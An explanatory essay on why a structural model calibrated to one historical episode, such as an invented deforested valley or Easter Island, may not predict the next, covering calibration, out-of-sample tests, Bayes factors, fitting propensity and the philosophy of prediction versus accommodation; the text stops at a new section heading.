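# Why a model that fits one historical episode may fail on the next, and how to test it

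## What it means for a structural model to fit a historical episode

The equations or rules of a structural model represent what its builders think caused an outcome. A historical episode, or case, is one event or one continuous run of events, such as a battle or a country's industrialisation. Researchers have built structural models of battles, vanished settlements and the start of industrial growth, and they commonly judge a model by how well its output matches the record of the episode. The match is sometimes very close, but a close match is usually weaker evidence about the next battle or country than it appears to be.

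The simpler alternative is to draw a curve through the data. An analyst summarising 500 years of population figures can take a flexible formula and adjust its coefficients until the line passes near the points. The formula doesn't refer to births, food or land. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that machine-learning methods search a very large set of formulas for the one that fits best, while an economic model allows only formulas with a structure chosen in advance, so that the fitted numbers have a meaning.

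In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) follow the economists Jacob Marschak and Leonid Hurwicz in counting a feature as structural only if it stays the same when the environment changes. For example, if wages have varied in the past for reasons unconnected with people's taste for work, an analyst can estimate the effect of wages on working hours directly from the record. But if a government plans a complicated tax that nobody has ever paid, there is no such record, and the analyst needs something more basic, such as workers' preferences between money and leisure. The analyst has to assume that the tax won't change those preferences, because putting them in an equation doesn't make them stable.

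### An invented valley

Suppose that 400 people settle an empty, wooded valley and live off the woodland. Let *S* be the share of the original woodland still standing and *P* the number of people in thousands, and let time move in steps of 50 years. Two equations carry the valley from one step to the next:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + r\,S_t(1 - S_t) - h\,P_t\,S_t$$

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + P_t\,(S_t - m)$$

The woodland regrows at a rate set by *r*, and regrowth slows as the valley fills with trees. People cut the woodland down at a rate set by *h*, the share of the standing woodland that a thousand people remove in 50 years. The population grows when the woodland share is above *m* and shrinks when it is below. These three numbers are the model's parameters, and its inputs are the starting values, *P* = 0.4 and *S* = 1.

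This run uses *r* = 0.1, *h* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5, and starts with 400 people and a full woodland. In the first step, the woodland has no room to regrow, and the people remove 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of it, leaving 92%. The population grows by 1 − 0.5, or half, to 600. As the step repeats, the population climbs to about 1,420 in year 250, by which time less than half the woodland is left, and then falls to about 440 by year 500.

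Suppose archaeologists have estimated the population at five dates by counting house floors. The gap between each estimate and the model's figure for that date is called a residual.

| Year | Estimated population | Model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 852 | 48 |
| 200 | 1,300 | 1,338 | −38 |
| 300 | 1,400 | 1,323 | 77 |
| 400 | 800 | 850 | −50 |
| 500 | 450 | 439 | 11 |

The residuals are small because the modeller tuned *h* to make them small. This is calibration, which means choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces known facts. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes it as tuning the model until the simulated and observed values match. At *h* = 0.1 the simulated population reaches about 2,400 and doesn't peak until year 350, which is far too many people for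 the house floors. At *h* = 0.2 the curve fits. The result is a post hoc fit, meaning agreement with an outcome that the modeller already knew when building or calibrating the model.

A polynomial with five coefficients would fit these five dates even better, because it can pass through every estimate exactly. Extended to year 600, however, it gives 2,650 people, while the valley model gives about 210. The valley model's equations at least rule out a nearly sixfold rebound in a valley with a fifth of its trees left, though this doesn't show that the model is right.

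### Where the parameter values come from

The source of each of the three numbers matters a good deal. Suppose *r* comes from a botanist's measurements of how fast the same species regrows on cleared plots elsewhere. Then *r* is fixed from outside evidence, without using the population record. Nobody recorded how much wood the settlers cut, so *h* is a free parameter, whose value the modeller chose to make the output match the data. Now suppose *m* = 0.5 appears in the computer code without a source, and the model's description doesn't state it, justify it or give an uncertainty for it. Then *m* is an unspecified parameter, even though the model needs it to run.

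Unspecified parameters can affect the result as much as any other. Lowering *m* from 0.5 to 0.4, with everything else unchanged, raises the valley's peak population by about 500 people, to about 1,920. A reader also can't tell whether the modeller chose 0.5 before looking at the house floors or after trying a dozen other values. If it was after, *m* is an undeclared second free parameter.

Published models mix these sorts of number, and some papers are more open about it than others. The valley is a simplified version of the model that Brander and Taylor (1998) built in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* to explain why the island's population rose to perhaps 10,000 and then fell. The maximum size of the resource, 12,000 units, is a choice of scale. The share of labour that went into food and other harvesting, 0.4, is based on evidence that it was somewhat under half. They link the regrowth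 rate, 4% a decade, to the slow growth of the island's palm, a link they call "plausible but very rough". Anderies and Bozicevic, of Arizona State University, have since written the model in a few lines of code that show all six parameter values and both starting values.

Modellers set some other parameters by convention. Many models of how people plan ahead need a discount factor, the weight a person gives next year's welfare relative to this year's. Galiani and Pantano report that researchers commonly use a customary figure because the data rarely determine it. For simulations of whole economies and organisations, Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, proposed a stricter rule that parameters should come from interviews, surveys and engineering data about the parts of the system, and never from the overall series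 the model is supposed to reproduce. Modellers of vanished societies often cannot follow this rule, but where it can be followed, a good fit is much stronger evidence for the model because the series was not used to set the parameters.

### Measuring the fit

R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that the model reproduces, and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the valley, the squared residuals add up to about 12,300. The five estimates average 970, and their squared distances from that average add up to 598,000. R-squared is therefore 1 − 12,300/598,000, or about 0.98.

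A high R-squared sounds impressive, but it is easy to get. OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model*, a page from an online forecasting textbook, relates the number of air passengers in Australia to rice production in Guinea over 42 years and gets an R-squared of 0.958. The two are unrelated, but both rose over that period. A low R-squared can also mislead. Sterman points out that a model of long-run growth may leave out the business cycle on purpose, and will then get the trend right but miss the yearly figures.

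All five estimates in the table are in-sample, meaning that the modeller used them to build or calibrate the model. Data not used this way are out-of-sample. If the archaeologists later date a sixth layer of houses to year 600, that layer would provide an out-of-sample test of the model's figure of about 210 people. The modeller could also run such a test now by calibrating *h* on the first three dates and holding back the last two. Modellers hold data back because, as Liang explains, a flexible enough formula can overfit, meaning that it matches the quirks of the data it was fitted to, and only out-of-sample data will expose this.

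The separation between calibration data and test data is easy to lose. Oreskes and colleagues describe a routine among hydrologists, who calibrate a groundwater model on one part of the data and then "verify" it on the rest. The model typically fits the second part poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again, which turns that part into calibration data too.

### Five hundred years, one case

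If a parish clerk had counted the valley's people every year, the modeller would have 500 figures instead of five. The fit would look much better documented, but it would still cover only one case.

Part of the reason is that neighbouring years resemble each other. Most of the people alive in year 301 were alive in year 300, so the second count adds little to the first. Even if each count added more, the extra counts would only improve the estimate of *h* for this valley, perhaps narrowing it from "about 0.2" to 0.204. They can't show how *h* differs between valleys, because the record contains only one value of it. The record also contains only one sequence of chance events. Sterman compares the history of a social system to a single run of a simulation that has chance built into it. A drought in year 120, or an unusually stubborn headman, affects every later figure in the series, and more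 counts from the same valley can't show what would have happened without it.

Getting more cases means studying more places. Brander and Taylor say that any explanation of Easter Island should also fit the evidence from the other islands of Polynesia, including 12 that people had settled and left before Europeans arrived.

There are still decent reasons to model a single episode. Often only one is on record, or only one is recorded in any detail. Some people want to know why this valley emptied. Others want to know what would have happened if each household had cut half as much wood, and a structural model can answer that counterfactual question, while a curve can't. In the valley model, this is the run with *h* = 0.1. The population still rises and falls, but it peaks a century later and about 1,500 people remain in year 500. Some people also want to forecast by analogy. Brander and Taylor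 open by asking whether the world, or some part of it, might be on a path like Easter Island's. Political scientists have long studied single countries for a similar purpose. In *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, Gerring (2004) defines a case study as the intensive study of one unit with the aim of generalising to a larger set.

### What people take a good fit to show

People often use "the model fits" to make three different claims at once: that the model can reproduce the outcome, that it identifies the true causes, and that it will predict other cases.

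The table directly supports the claim about reproduction. That claim has some value because it wasn't obvious beforehand that overcutting alone could produce a rise and fall of about the right size and speed. A model that can't reproduce that pattern has a fault somewhere. Sterman calls historical fit a "weak test" but insists in the same paper that a model has to pass it.

Oreskes and colleagues identify a familiar fallacy in concluding that a model has the true causes because its output matches the record. A correct model would match, but so may a different model, or one in which two errors cancel out. Suppose a disease reached the valley around year 250. A modeller free to choose its arrival date and death rate could produce much the same population curve without assuming that any trees were felled. The house floors are consistent with both accounts. A core of old pollen from the valley's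 lake might distinguish between them, because it would show whether the woodland really shrank.

The best-known real example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, in which households with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves end up sharply separated. The model produces the pattern, but most scholars attribute segregation in American cities to long-term discrimination in policy, finance and urban development. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, class the model as an exploration of what could happen and warn that offering it as the explanation plays down that history.

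A model that has the causes right won't necessarily predict well. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) treats explaining and predicting as separate goals, with separate kinds of uncertainty, and notes that predictive models are meant for observations nobody has yet made. Aldana and colleagues observe that a model can often predict without representing any mechanism. Oreskes and colleagues give two reasons why a model with the right mechanism can still predict badly. An error in the inputs may be too small to notice over the years on record but grow large over a longer span, and conditions may change.

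Economists who prefer structural models argue that real causes should carry over to new settings better than patterns peculiar to one dataset. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) offers some evidence for this. It compared economic models of how people value simple lotteries with two machine-learning algorithms, on settings other than the ones used for fitting, and the economic models transferred more reliably. But experimenters can collect lottery choices repeatedly, from new people in new places, to check what carries over, whereas the valley emptied only once. Even if overcutting was the cause, a neighbouring valley may have had better axes, or terraced fields that fed people after the trees were gone, and then its *h* and *m* were different. To forecast that valley's population, a modeller has to supply both numbers before knowing how the population fared.

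## How far one agreeing case should change belief

A reader who sees the valley model's curve pass close to five house-floor estimates will probably take overcutting more seriously. How much more depends on facts a graph of the fit doesn't show.

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler objected to their field's habit of supporting a theory with free parameters by showing that its equations closely match the data. A reader can't tell from the match how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted. Nor can the reader tell how firmly the data rule those results out, since a rough measurement is compatible with almost any result. The reader also can't tell how likely other results were, and perhaps nothing that the theory forbids was ever going to happen.

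If a model could fit any result, one agreeing case should not change belief in it at all. In 1976 an author using the name Sue Do Nihm published, as a joke, a "polynomial law of sensation", under which the felt strength of a stimulus is a polynomial function of its physical strength. *Model Comparison*, a textbook chapter on psychological models, tries out the law on simulated data. With enough terms the law fits any set of measurements perfectly, so no experiment could count for or against it.

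Roberts and Pashler add that there seems to be no case in the history of psychology where a theory supported mainly by good fits led to demonstrable progress. This is only suggestive, because most theories in any field lead to no progress, however people test them. After the paper came out, Roberts wrote in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology* that psychologists had been supporting theories with good fits for more than 50 years and were still doing it.

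Researchers who accept the complaint usually report a measure of the model's complexity next to its fit. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, considers this inadequate because complexity shows only that a bad fit was possible, while a strong test requires that a bad fit was plausible. A theory of the valley might rule out a population of ten million, but that would be a weak test because nobody expected ten million. Vanpaemel therefore compares two distributions, which are fixed before anyone consults the new data. The "prior predictive" gives the outcomes that the theory predicts, averaged over the parameter values that its author considers reasonable. The "data prior" gives the outcomes that look plausible on other grounds, such as earlier results. If the theory excludes some of those plausible outcomes, the new data could plausibly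 contradict it.

### Putting a number on one match

A precise forecast that comes true impresses people more than a vague one. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster says it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another says it will rain on the 3rd, 4th and 7th. A 30-day month has over a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast is right in 4,060 of them and the second in one.

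The Bayes factor turns this intuition into arithmetic. It is how many times more probable the observed outcome is under one hypothesis than under another, and it converts the odds on a model before the evidence into the odds after it:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{background})}$$

In a hypothetical example, two models predict what percentage of its people a valley loses in a collapse. The rigid model gives a 10% probability to each of the 10 points from 70 to 80. The flexible model gives 1.25% to each of the 80 points from 15 to 95. The background hypothesis, that the model being tested is wrong and something else is going on, gives 1% to each point from 0 to 100. The outcome turns out to be 74.

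Both models match and would look equally good on a graph, but the Bayes factor against the background is 10 for the rigid model and 1.25 for the flexible one. Suppose the reader compares each model separately with the background and initially gives it a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. The odds rise to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for the rigid model, a probability of about 71%, and to 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125 for the flexible model, a probability of about 24%.

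A poor historical record weakens the evidence. If the record shows only that between 50 and 90% of the population was lost, the rigid model still gives that range a probability of 100%, but the background hypothesis gives it 40%, so the factor drops from 10 to 2.5. The evidence is also weaker when the outcome was already expected. If collapses elsewhere had usually cost 70 to 80% of the population, the background hypothesis might already put half its probability in that range, and the factor would be only 2.

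| Situation | Rigid model: factor, and new probability | Flexible model: factor, and new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record, no outcome expected over others | 10, 71% | 1.25, 24% |
| Record shows only "between 50 and 90" | 2.5, 38% | 1.25, 24% |
| Exact record, 70 to 80 already expected | 2, 33% | 0.25, 6% |

In the bottom row, the flexible model lost most of its support even though it matched the outcome, because that outcome was four times as probable under the background hypothesis as under the flexible model.

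Van Dongen and colleagues make a similar comparison using an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. Under a vague hypothesis, the first treatment succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. Under a specific one, the success rates are 20 to 30% and 70 to 80%. The background allows any pair of rates. The imagined results are 25% and 75%, the midpoints of the specific hypothesis's ranges. With 20 patients per treatment, the factor is 16.53 for the specific hypothesis and 3.89 for the vague one. With only four patients per treatment, the factors are 4.37 and 2.64, so the specific hypothesis gets more support from eight patients than the vague one gets from 40.

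More patients wouldn't help the vague hypothesis much, because it covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates and so its factor can never exceed 4. For the same reason, the flexible model on the 0 to 100 scale has a ceiling of 1.25, and doubling or tripling the precision of the historical records wouldn't raise it. Van Dongen and colleagues stress that specific hypotheses in turn carry a risk, because support for them drops quickly towards zero once the results fall outside the predicted range.

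They also have two complaints about Vanpaemel's proposal. It doesn't specify how many plausible outcomes a theory has to exclude, and even their vague hypothesis counts as open to a strong test. It also examines a theory on its own, whereas they think a theory always needs a competitor. The second complaint matters a great deal for historical models, because a rigid model can have a factor of 10 against "anything could happen" but a factor of 1 against a serious rival. Disease could have produced the valley's curve too, so the house floors don't change the odds between disease and overcutting.

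The models on the 0 to 100 scale had stated ranges, but the modeller has to work out the range for a calibrated model. Calculating the Bayes factor requires averaging over all the parameter values that seemed reasonable beforehand. The curve with the best values always looks like a precise prediction, even though the modeller found those values by looking at the answer. Suppose *h*, the rate of cutting in the valley, could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Across that range, the model's peak population falls from about 2,400 to about 930. If a valley of that size could have held anything from 500 to 3,000 people at its peak, and the probability is even across both ranges, then matching the peak gives a factor of about 1.7. That raises a 20% chance to about 30%.

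The shape of the curve is a riskier prediction than its height, because the population rises and then falls within 500 years for every value of *h* in that range. Steady growth would therefore have refuted the model. But the modeller chose the equations knowing that the valley had emptied. Whether that prior knowledge matters is an old dispute. The standard example is Einstein's explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about.

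### One success is one trial

Someone making a forecast for a new valley may care less about whether the model is true than about how often it works. The model's hit rate, *p*, is the share of such cases it gets right. A reader with no idea of *p* might start with a uniform prior, under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

One success makes each possible hit rate *p* more likely in proportion to *p*, so the probability density becomes 2*p*, with a mean of 2/3. The chance that the hit rate is below any value *x* is *x*², which reaches 5% when *x* is about 0.22. After one success, the best estimate is therefore that the model works about two times in three, but there is a 25% chance that it fails more often than it succeeds, and we can't rule out that it works less than one time in four.

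| Successes in a row | Mean hit rate | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A reader needs to see 28 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the model works at least nine times in ten. A parish clerk's 500 annual counts would still be one success, because they all come from the same episode.

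Even these figures are too high, because the uniform prior assumes an average hit rate of 50% before any test, which is optimistic for a new model of social collapse. A reader who starts from an average of 20% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4) would raise it to 33% after one success.

The table's figures also hold only if the model could have failed. If the modeller would have kept adjusting parameters until the curve matched, success was certain whatever the hit rate, and the mean stays at 0.50. If adjustment would have turned four out of five failures into successes, one success raises the mean only to 0.52. One success therefore raises the mean less when a wrong model was likely to fit anyway.

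### How easily a model fits anything

Researchers can estimate a model's tendency to fit many different patterns of data by generating thousands of random datasets, fitting the model to each, and counting the good fits. Psychologists call this tendency fitting propensity, a term Kristopher Preacher introduced in 2006.

Counting free parameters is a quick substitute, and standard formulas for the accuracy a model loses on new data do little more than count them. But models with the same number of free parameters can differ in how much random data they fit. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues compared three models of the kind psychologists use to explain why answers to a questionnaire are correlated. In each model, one general trait affects the answers to all 16 questions, and narrower traits affect separate groups of questions. All three models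 have 48 free parameters, and they differ only in having three, four or five groups. Out of 10,000 random tables of correlations, the model with three groups fitted 41.7% well, the one with four fitted 35.0%, and the one with five fitted 29.6%. The cut-off for a good fit was arbitrary, but moving it wouldn't have changed the ranking.

The three-trait model, which most people would call simpler, is easier to fit than the five-trait model because of how each arranges its parameters. Sixteen questions form 120 pairs. Three large groups of questions can account for leftover correlations in 35 of those pairs, while five small groups can do so in only 18. *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) notes that one model can even have more parameters than another and a lower fitting propensity.

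The *Model Comparison* chapter adds that a model's flexibility also depends on the range of values each parameter may take. A quadratic curve can bend up or down, but only up if all its coefficients must be positive. In the valley, the botanist's measurements determine the regrowth rate *r*, so *r* adds no flexibility, but a cutting rate that may take any value adds a lot.

Some researchers doubt that a model's form matters much in practice. In 2022, Bader and Moshagen fitted common questionnaire models to three million random datasets and concluded that the number of parameters explained nearly all the differences in fitting propensity. Bonifay and colleagues reply that those comparisons didn't hold the number of parameters constant, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of form. Their own comparison found a gap of 12 percentage points between models with the same number of parameters,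 which is hard to explain except by form.

The dispute matters for a well-known theory in psychiatry, that a single general factor, the "p-factor", underlies mental disorders of all kinds. Hundreds of studies have appeared in about a decade, and most of the support comes from the good fit of a model with one general trait and several narrower ones. Such a model fits a very wide range of data. According to Bonifay and colleagues, researchers have widely mistaken its repeated good fits for successful replications, even though the estimated links between the general factor and particular symptoms differ markedly from study to study. A long run of successes justifies the high hit rates in the table only if the model could have failed each test.

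Fitting propensity is also a flawed measure, because most random data look nothing like real data. Bonifay and colleagues deliberately sampled from all possible tables of correlations, including ones that no sensible questionnaire would produce, so 29.6% isn't the chance of fitting a real questionnaire. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, criticised a related measure, the share of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. They found that it can misjudge complexity even when one model is a restricted version of another, and they recommended Bayes factors or tests on held-back data instead. Vanpaemel's objection also applies here, because a model that fits few random patterns may still fit every plausible one.

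A historical modeller could avoid this problem by inventing the test data more carefully. For the valley, the modeller could ask archaeologists for 1,000 population histories that they would have found believable before the dig, and calibrate the model on each. If the model reached an R-squared of 0.9 on 700 of them, reaching 0.9 on the real history would give a Bayes factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

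### When a model fails to fit

Sterman had reached a similar view in 1983, writing that historical fit "contributes little if anything to confidence". One reason is that a modeller can always match a given set of data as closely as anyone wants. Sterman quotes the economist Phelps Brown, who warned that many economic series rise and fall together, which makes it "fatally easy to get a good fit" with several different equations. Another reason is that small random shocks change the path a social system takes. Jay Forrester, who founded this school of modelling, had shown that because of these shocks, even a perfect model can't predict the system's exact path for more than about a quarter of one natural cycle. If a model follows every bump in a long record, its builder has probably fitted it to some of the shocks.

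A failure to fit is more informative than a good fit. Sterman writes that an unsatisfactory fit is often enough reason to dismiss a model. The Bayes factor is consistent with this. Suppose the flexible model on the 0 to 100 scale assigns a 4% probability to the 20 points outside its range. An outcome inside the range then has a factor of 1.2 and raises the reader's belief in the model from 20% to 23%, while an outcome outside it has a factor of 0.2 and lowers that belief from 20% to below 5%.

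A curve can differ from the record without the model failing in this sense. Sterman recommends splitting the average squared error into three parts: a constant gap between the model and the record, a difference in the size of their swings, and the remaining point-by-point mismatch. A large share for either of the first two usually suggests that an assumption is wrong. The third is often noise, or a short cycle that the modeller left out on purpose. For the valley the shares are about 4%, 3% and 93%, which looks good. However, the modeller tuned *h* to the same five estimates, and tuning tends to remove constant gaps whether or not the equations are right. The split is more informative when the parameters come from outside evidence, as Sterman wanted.

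A defender can also blame a real miss on something other than the theory. Robinson (2025) points out that a psychological theory takes on extra assumptions when someone applies it to a particular experiment, and historical models take on at least as many. If the valley's curve had missed the house floors badly, a defender could have suggested that the dates were wrong or that each house held eight people rather than five. Archaeologists could check both explanations by redating the floors and re-examining the size of the hearths and sleeping areas, but an explanation that nobody checks works like another free parameter.

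## Whether it matters that the outcome was already known

The valley's modeller already knew that the valley had emptied when writing the equations. Many people would trust the model more if it had been written before the archaeologists dug. Philosophers call this attitude predictivism. It holds that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theorist accommodated it, meaning built the theory to fit it.

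It is hard to say why that should be so. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first makes a prediction, tests it and is right. The second collects some evidence and alters a theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up, which it does. The third scientist seems to have cheated, but if all three end up with the same theory and the same data, the order of events in the laboratory can't change whether the theory implies the data.

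John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that prediction has any special value. Keynes called its peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, which makes the hypothesis stronger, and that a pure guess gets no extra support from being made before the data were seen.

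At the other extreme, the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts built into a theory can't support it at all, because they never had a chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose 1,000 draws, with the ticket put back each time, give 620 black ones, and we infer that about 62% of the tickets are black. The data support that hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them. But we knew beforehand how the draws work, so we needed the data only to estimate one number, and nobody has comparable knowledge of why valleys empty.

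Known outcomes also cause a technical difficulty for the Bayes factor. An outcome the reader already knows has a probability of 1, so on a strict reading it can't change the reader's mind. Howson's remedy is to use the probabilities the reader would have had without knowing the outcome. The earlier calculation for the valley's peak population did this.

### Two explanations of Mercury's orbit

The standard test case is Mercury. The point in its elliptical orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an excess that it could not explain. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) per century.

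In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, supplies the missing amount. The extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2\,a\,(1-e^2)}$$

Here *GM* is the strength of the Sun's gravity, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the longest diameter of the orbit and *e* measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds a century. Scientists had measured all four quantities for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

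Twenty-one years earlier, the American astronomer Asaph Hall had also matched Mercury's orbit. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Hall suggested a power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, choosing the last two digits to fit Mercury's observed motion. The change adds π × 0.00000016 radians to each orbit, which again comes to 43 arcseconds over a century.

Hall's and Einstein's explanations of Mercury's orbit both fit the same number, and both came decades after astronomers had found it. So if Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's explanation much more strongly than Hall's, the reason can't be how closely the explanation fits or when the number was discovered.

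This is awkward for the oldest form of predictivism, held by Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. They required novelty in time, so a fact counted as a prediction only if nobody knew it, or people expected the opposite, when the theory was constructed. By that rule, general relativity gets no special credit for explaining Mercury's orbit but a lot for predicting the bending of starlight, first measured during an eclipse in 1919. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks whether we should really believe general relativity less if Einstein had proposed it after the starlight measurements. The historian Stephen Brush studied how physicists received those measurements and argued that their novelty did not add to physicists' confidence in the theory.

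### Whether the theory needed the fact

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed replacing novelty in time with what philosophers now call novelty in use. On this view a known fact, such as Mercury's orbit in Zahar's example, can still count as a prediction if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory.

It is not entirely clear whether Einstein used Mercury's anomaly in developing his theory, and John Earman and Clark Glymour have disputed Zahar's reading of the history. Einstein certainly had the anomaly in mind. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds, and he later gave that failure as one of his reasons for dropping the version. Douglas and Magnus point out that it is fairly easy to find out when someone learned a fact and much harder to find out whether they used it. Other philosophers object to considering how a theorist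 used the evidence at all. Jarrett Leplin complained that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no obvious bearing on how well supported the theory is.

John Worrall, who had defended novelty in use alongside Zahar, came to think that the important question was whether scientists *needed* the fact to construct the theory. In his account, a theory has a core idea and free parameters, whose values the core idea doesn't fix. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands then support the claim that light is a wave *of that length*, but only if there are separate grounds for thinking that light is a wave. They don't support the core idea itself, because the physicist assumed it when calculating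 the wavelength.

A result supports a core idea itself when it follows from that idea without extra assumptions adjusted to fit the result. For example, the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This has to happen if the Earth is a planet that overtakes others or is overtaken by them. Ptolemy's astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an extra circle to each planet's path and adjust it until the backward loops matched what they observed.

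Worrall's test separates Einstein from Hall without considering what either man had in mind. General relativity gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds regardless, but the last two digits of Hall's exponent came only from Mercury. Hall's law could still have gained support from other orbits, because the exponent he fixed applied to all of them. But it implied an extra turn of nearly 140 arcseconds a century in the Moon's orbit, which Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion ruled out in the early twentieth century.

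Worrall, quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation*, cares whether the outcome was already known because any core idea can have the right consequences if enough is added to it. Having the right consequences is therefore not enough reason to prefer one core idea to another. Similarly, someone modelling a vanished society with an adjustable number can make drought, invasion, disease or overcutting empty the valley at the right date.

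### Whether a false theory would have failed

Deborah Mayo thinks the timing and use of evidence are both proxies for the severity of the test. A theory passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false.

Severity often favours prediction, but not always, as Mayo's example of a school class shows. A teacher calculates and announces the pupils' average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The teacher built this claim entirely from the data, so it was bound to fit them. Giere would conclude that the fit is worthless. According to Mayo, that conclusion confuses being bound to fit whatever the data are with being bound to fit even if the claim is false. The teacher's method would have produced a claim that fitted any set of scores, but a false claim about the average could not have fitted the actual ones.

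Her example of a bad accommodation is a study that compared many features of infancy, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The study found several strong correlations. If it had compared 100 pairs of unrelated features and traits, about five would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. A researcher who proposes a theory about weaning and nail-biting after looking through the results has given the theory hardly any chance to fail.

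Mercury's orbit was a severe test for Einstein because a wrong theory could fail it, as one of his did in 1913 when its calculated value was off by 25 arcseconds. The orbit did not test Hall's modified law, because Hall could have chosen a power to match 20 or 60 arcseconds just as well.

The 1913 failure also raises the worry that theorists can discard drafts of a theory without free parameters until one fits. If each false draft has a 2% chance of matching a known fact by accident, then after 35 drafts at least one accidental match is more likely than not. Einstein had far fewer than 35 complete theories of gravity to choose from, but a modeller with a laptop can try that many sets of equations in an afternoon, and usually nobody records how many were tried.

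### Prediction as a sign of good method

Most predictivists now defend a weaker position, that prediction matters only as a sign of something else that has value in itself. Patrick Maher's example is a coin tossed 99 times, with no visible pattern in the results. One person wrote down all 99 results in advance, and another wrote them down afterwards. Both now say that the next toss will be heads. We would trust the first person more, even though the two lists are identical, because that person must have some method. Marc Lange noticed that this difference mostly disappears if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern.

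Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accurate predictions are a sign that a theory hasn't been overfitted, as it may be when someone has all the data while building it. They imagine a modeller, Penny, who builds her theory from the first part of a dataset and predicts the rest accurately, and another, Annie, who builds hers from all of it. Which theory we should expect to do better on new data depends on what else we know.

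| What we know | Better bet |
|---|---|
| Both have the same theory | Neither |
| Both theories, each with a score that rewards fit and charges for complexity | The higher score |
| Each fitted her own data exactly | Penny |
| Each chose her theory by that score | Annie, who used more data |
| Nothing about the theories or methods | Penny |

Prediction helps in the third and fifth rows, where we can't inspect the theories and have reason to suspect, or can't rule out, that Annie overfitted. For Mercury, we can see that the formula has no adjustable number, so we don't need prediction as evidence against overfitting. Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists never see everything so clearly, and that the assumptions behind such scores don't always hold. Peter Lipton similarly argued that general relativity is so complicated that even experts might not notice if its author had adjusted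 part of it to fit a known fact, so it is reassuring to learn that he didn't.

According to Syrjänen, Lee also criticises the argument from overfitting and thinks the advantage holds in fewer cases than Hitchcock and Sober allow. Penny's success is evidence of good method only if someone who balances simplicity against fit is more likely to succeed than someone who overfits. The argument relies on two inequalities of this sort, and Lee sees no good reason to believe the second. Historical records where such an inequality would fail are easy to find. If Penny had annual counts from the valley, fitted the even years and predicted the odd ones, a curve that followed every bump would also predict well, because counts in neighbouring years are nearly the same.

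Syrjänen goes further and argues that prediction has no general or substantial advantage in science. A successful prediction impresses us partly because it adds data, often from an independent source, but someone who fits a model to the old and new data together gets that benefit too. Suppose one researcher fits a model to 200 data points and predicts another 200 reasonably well, while a second fits a roughly equally simple model to all 400. If both also check for overfitting in the standard ways, Syrjänen sees no reason to prefer the first model. A simple model fitted to 500 points would be better than one fitted to 100 and tested on 100. Prediction also has weaknesses, since many theorists make many attempts over a long time and some will succeed by luck.

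Syrjänen does allow prediction a modest advantage when we know little about the model and how its author chose it, the sample is small, and it is unclear whether there is a real effect to find. That describes most models of vanished societies fairly well. He would prefer to collect more data, but a modeller with a single valley can't do that. So even if he is right about science in general, a successful prediction would still add some support for a model of this kind.

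### When old data are more trustworthy

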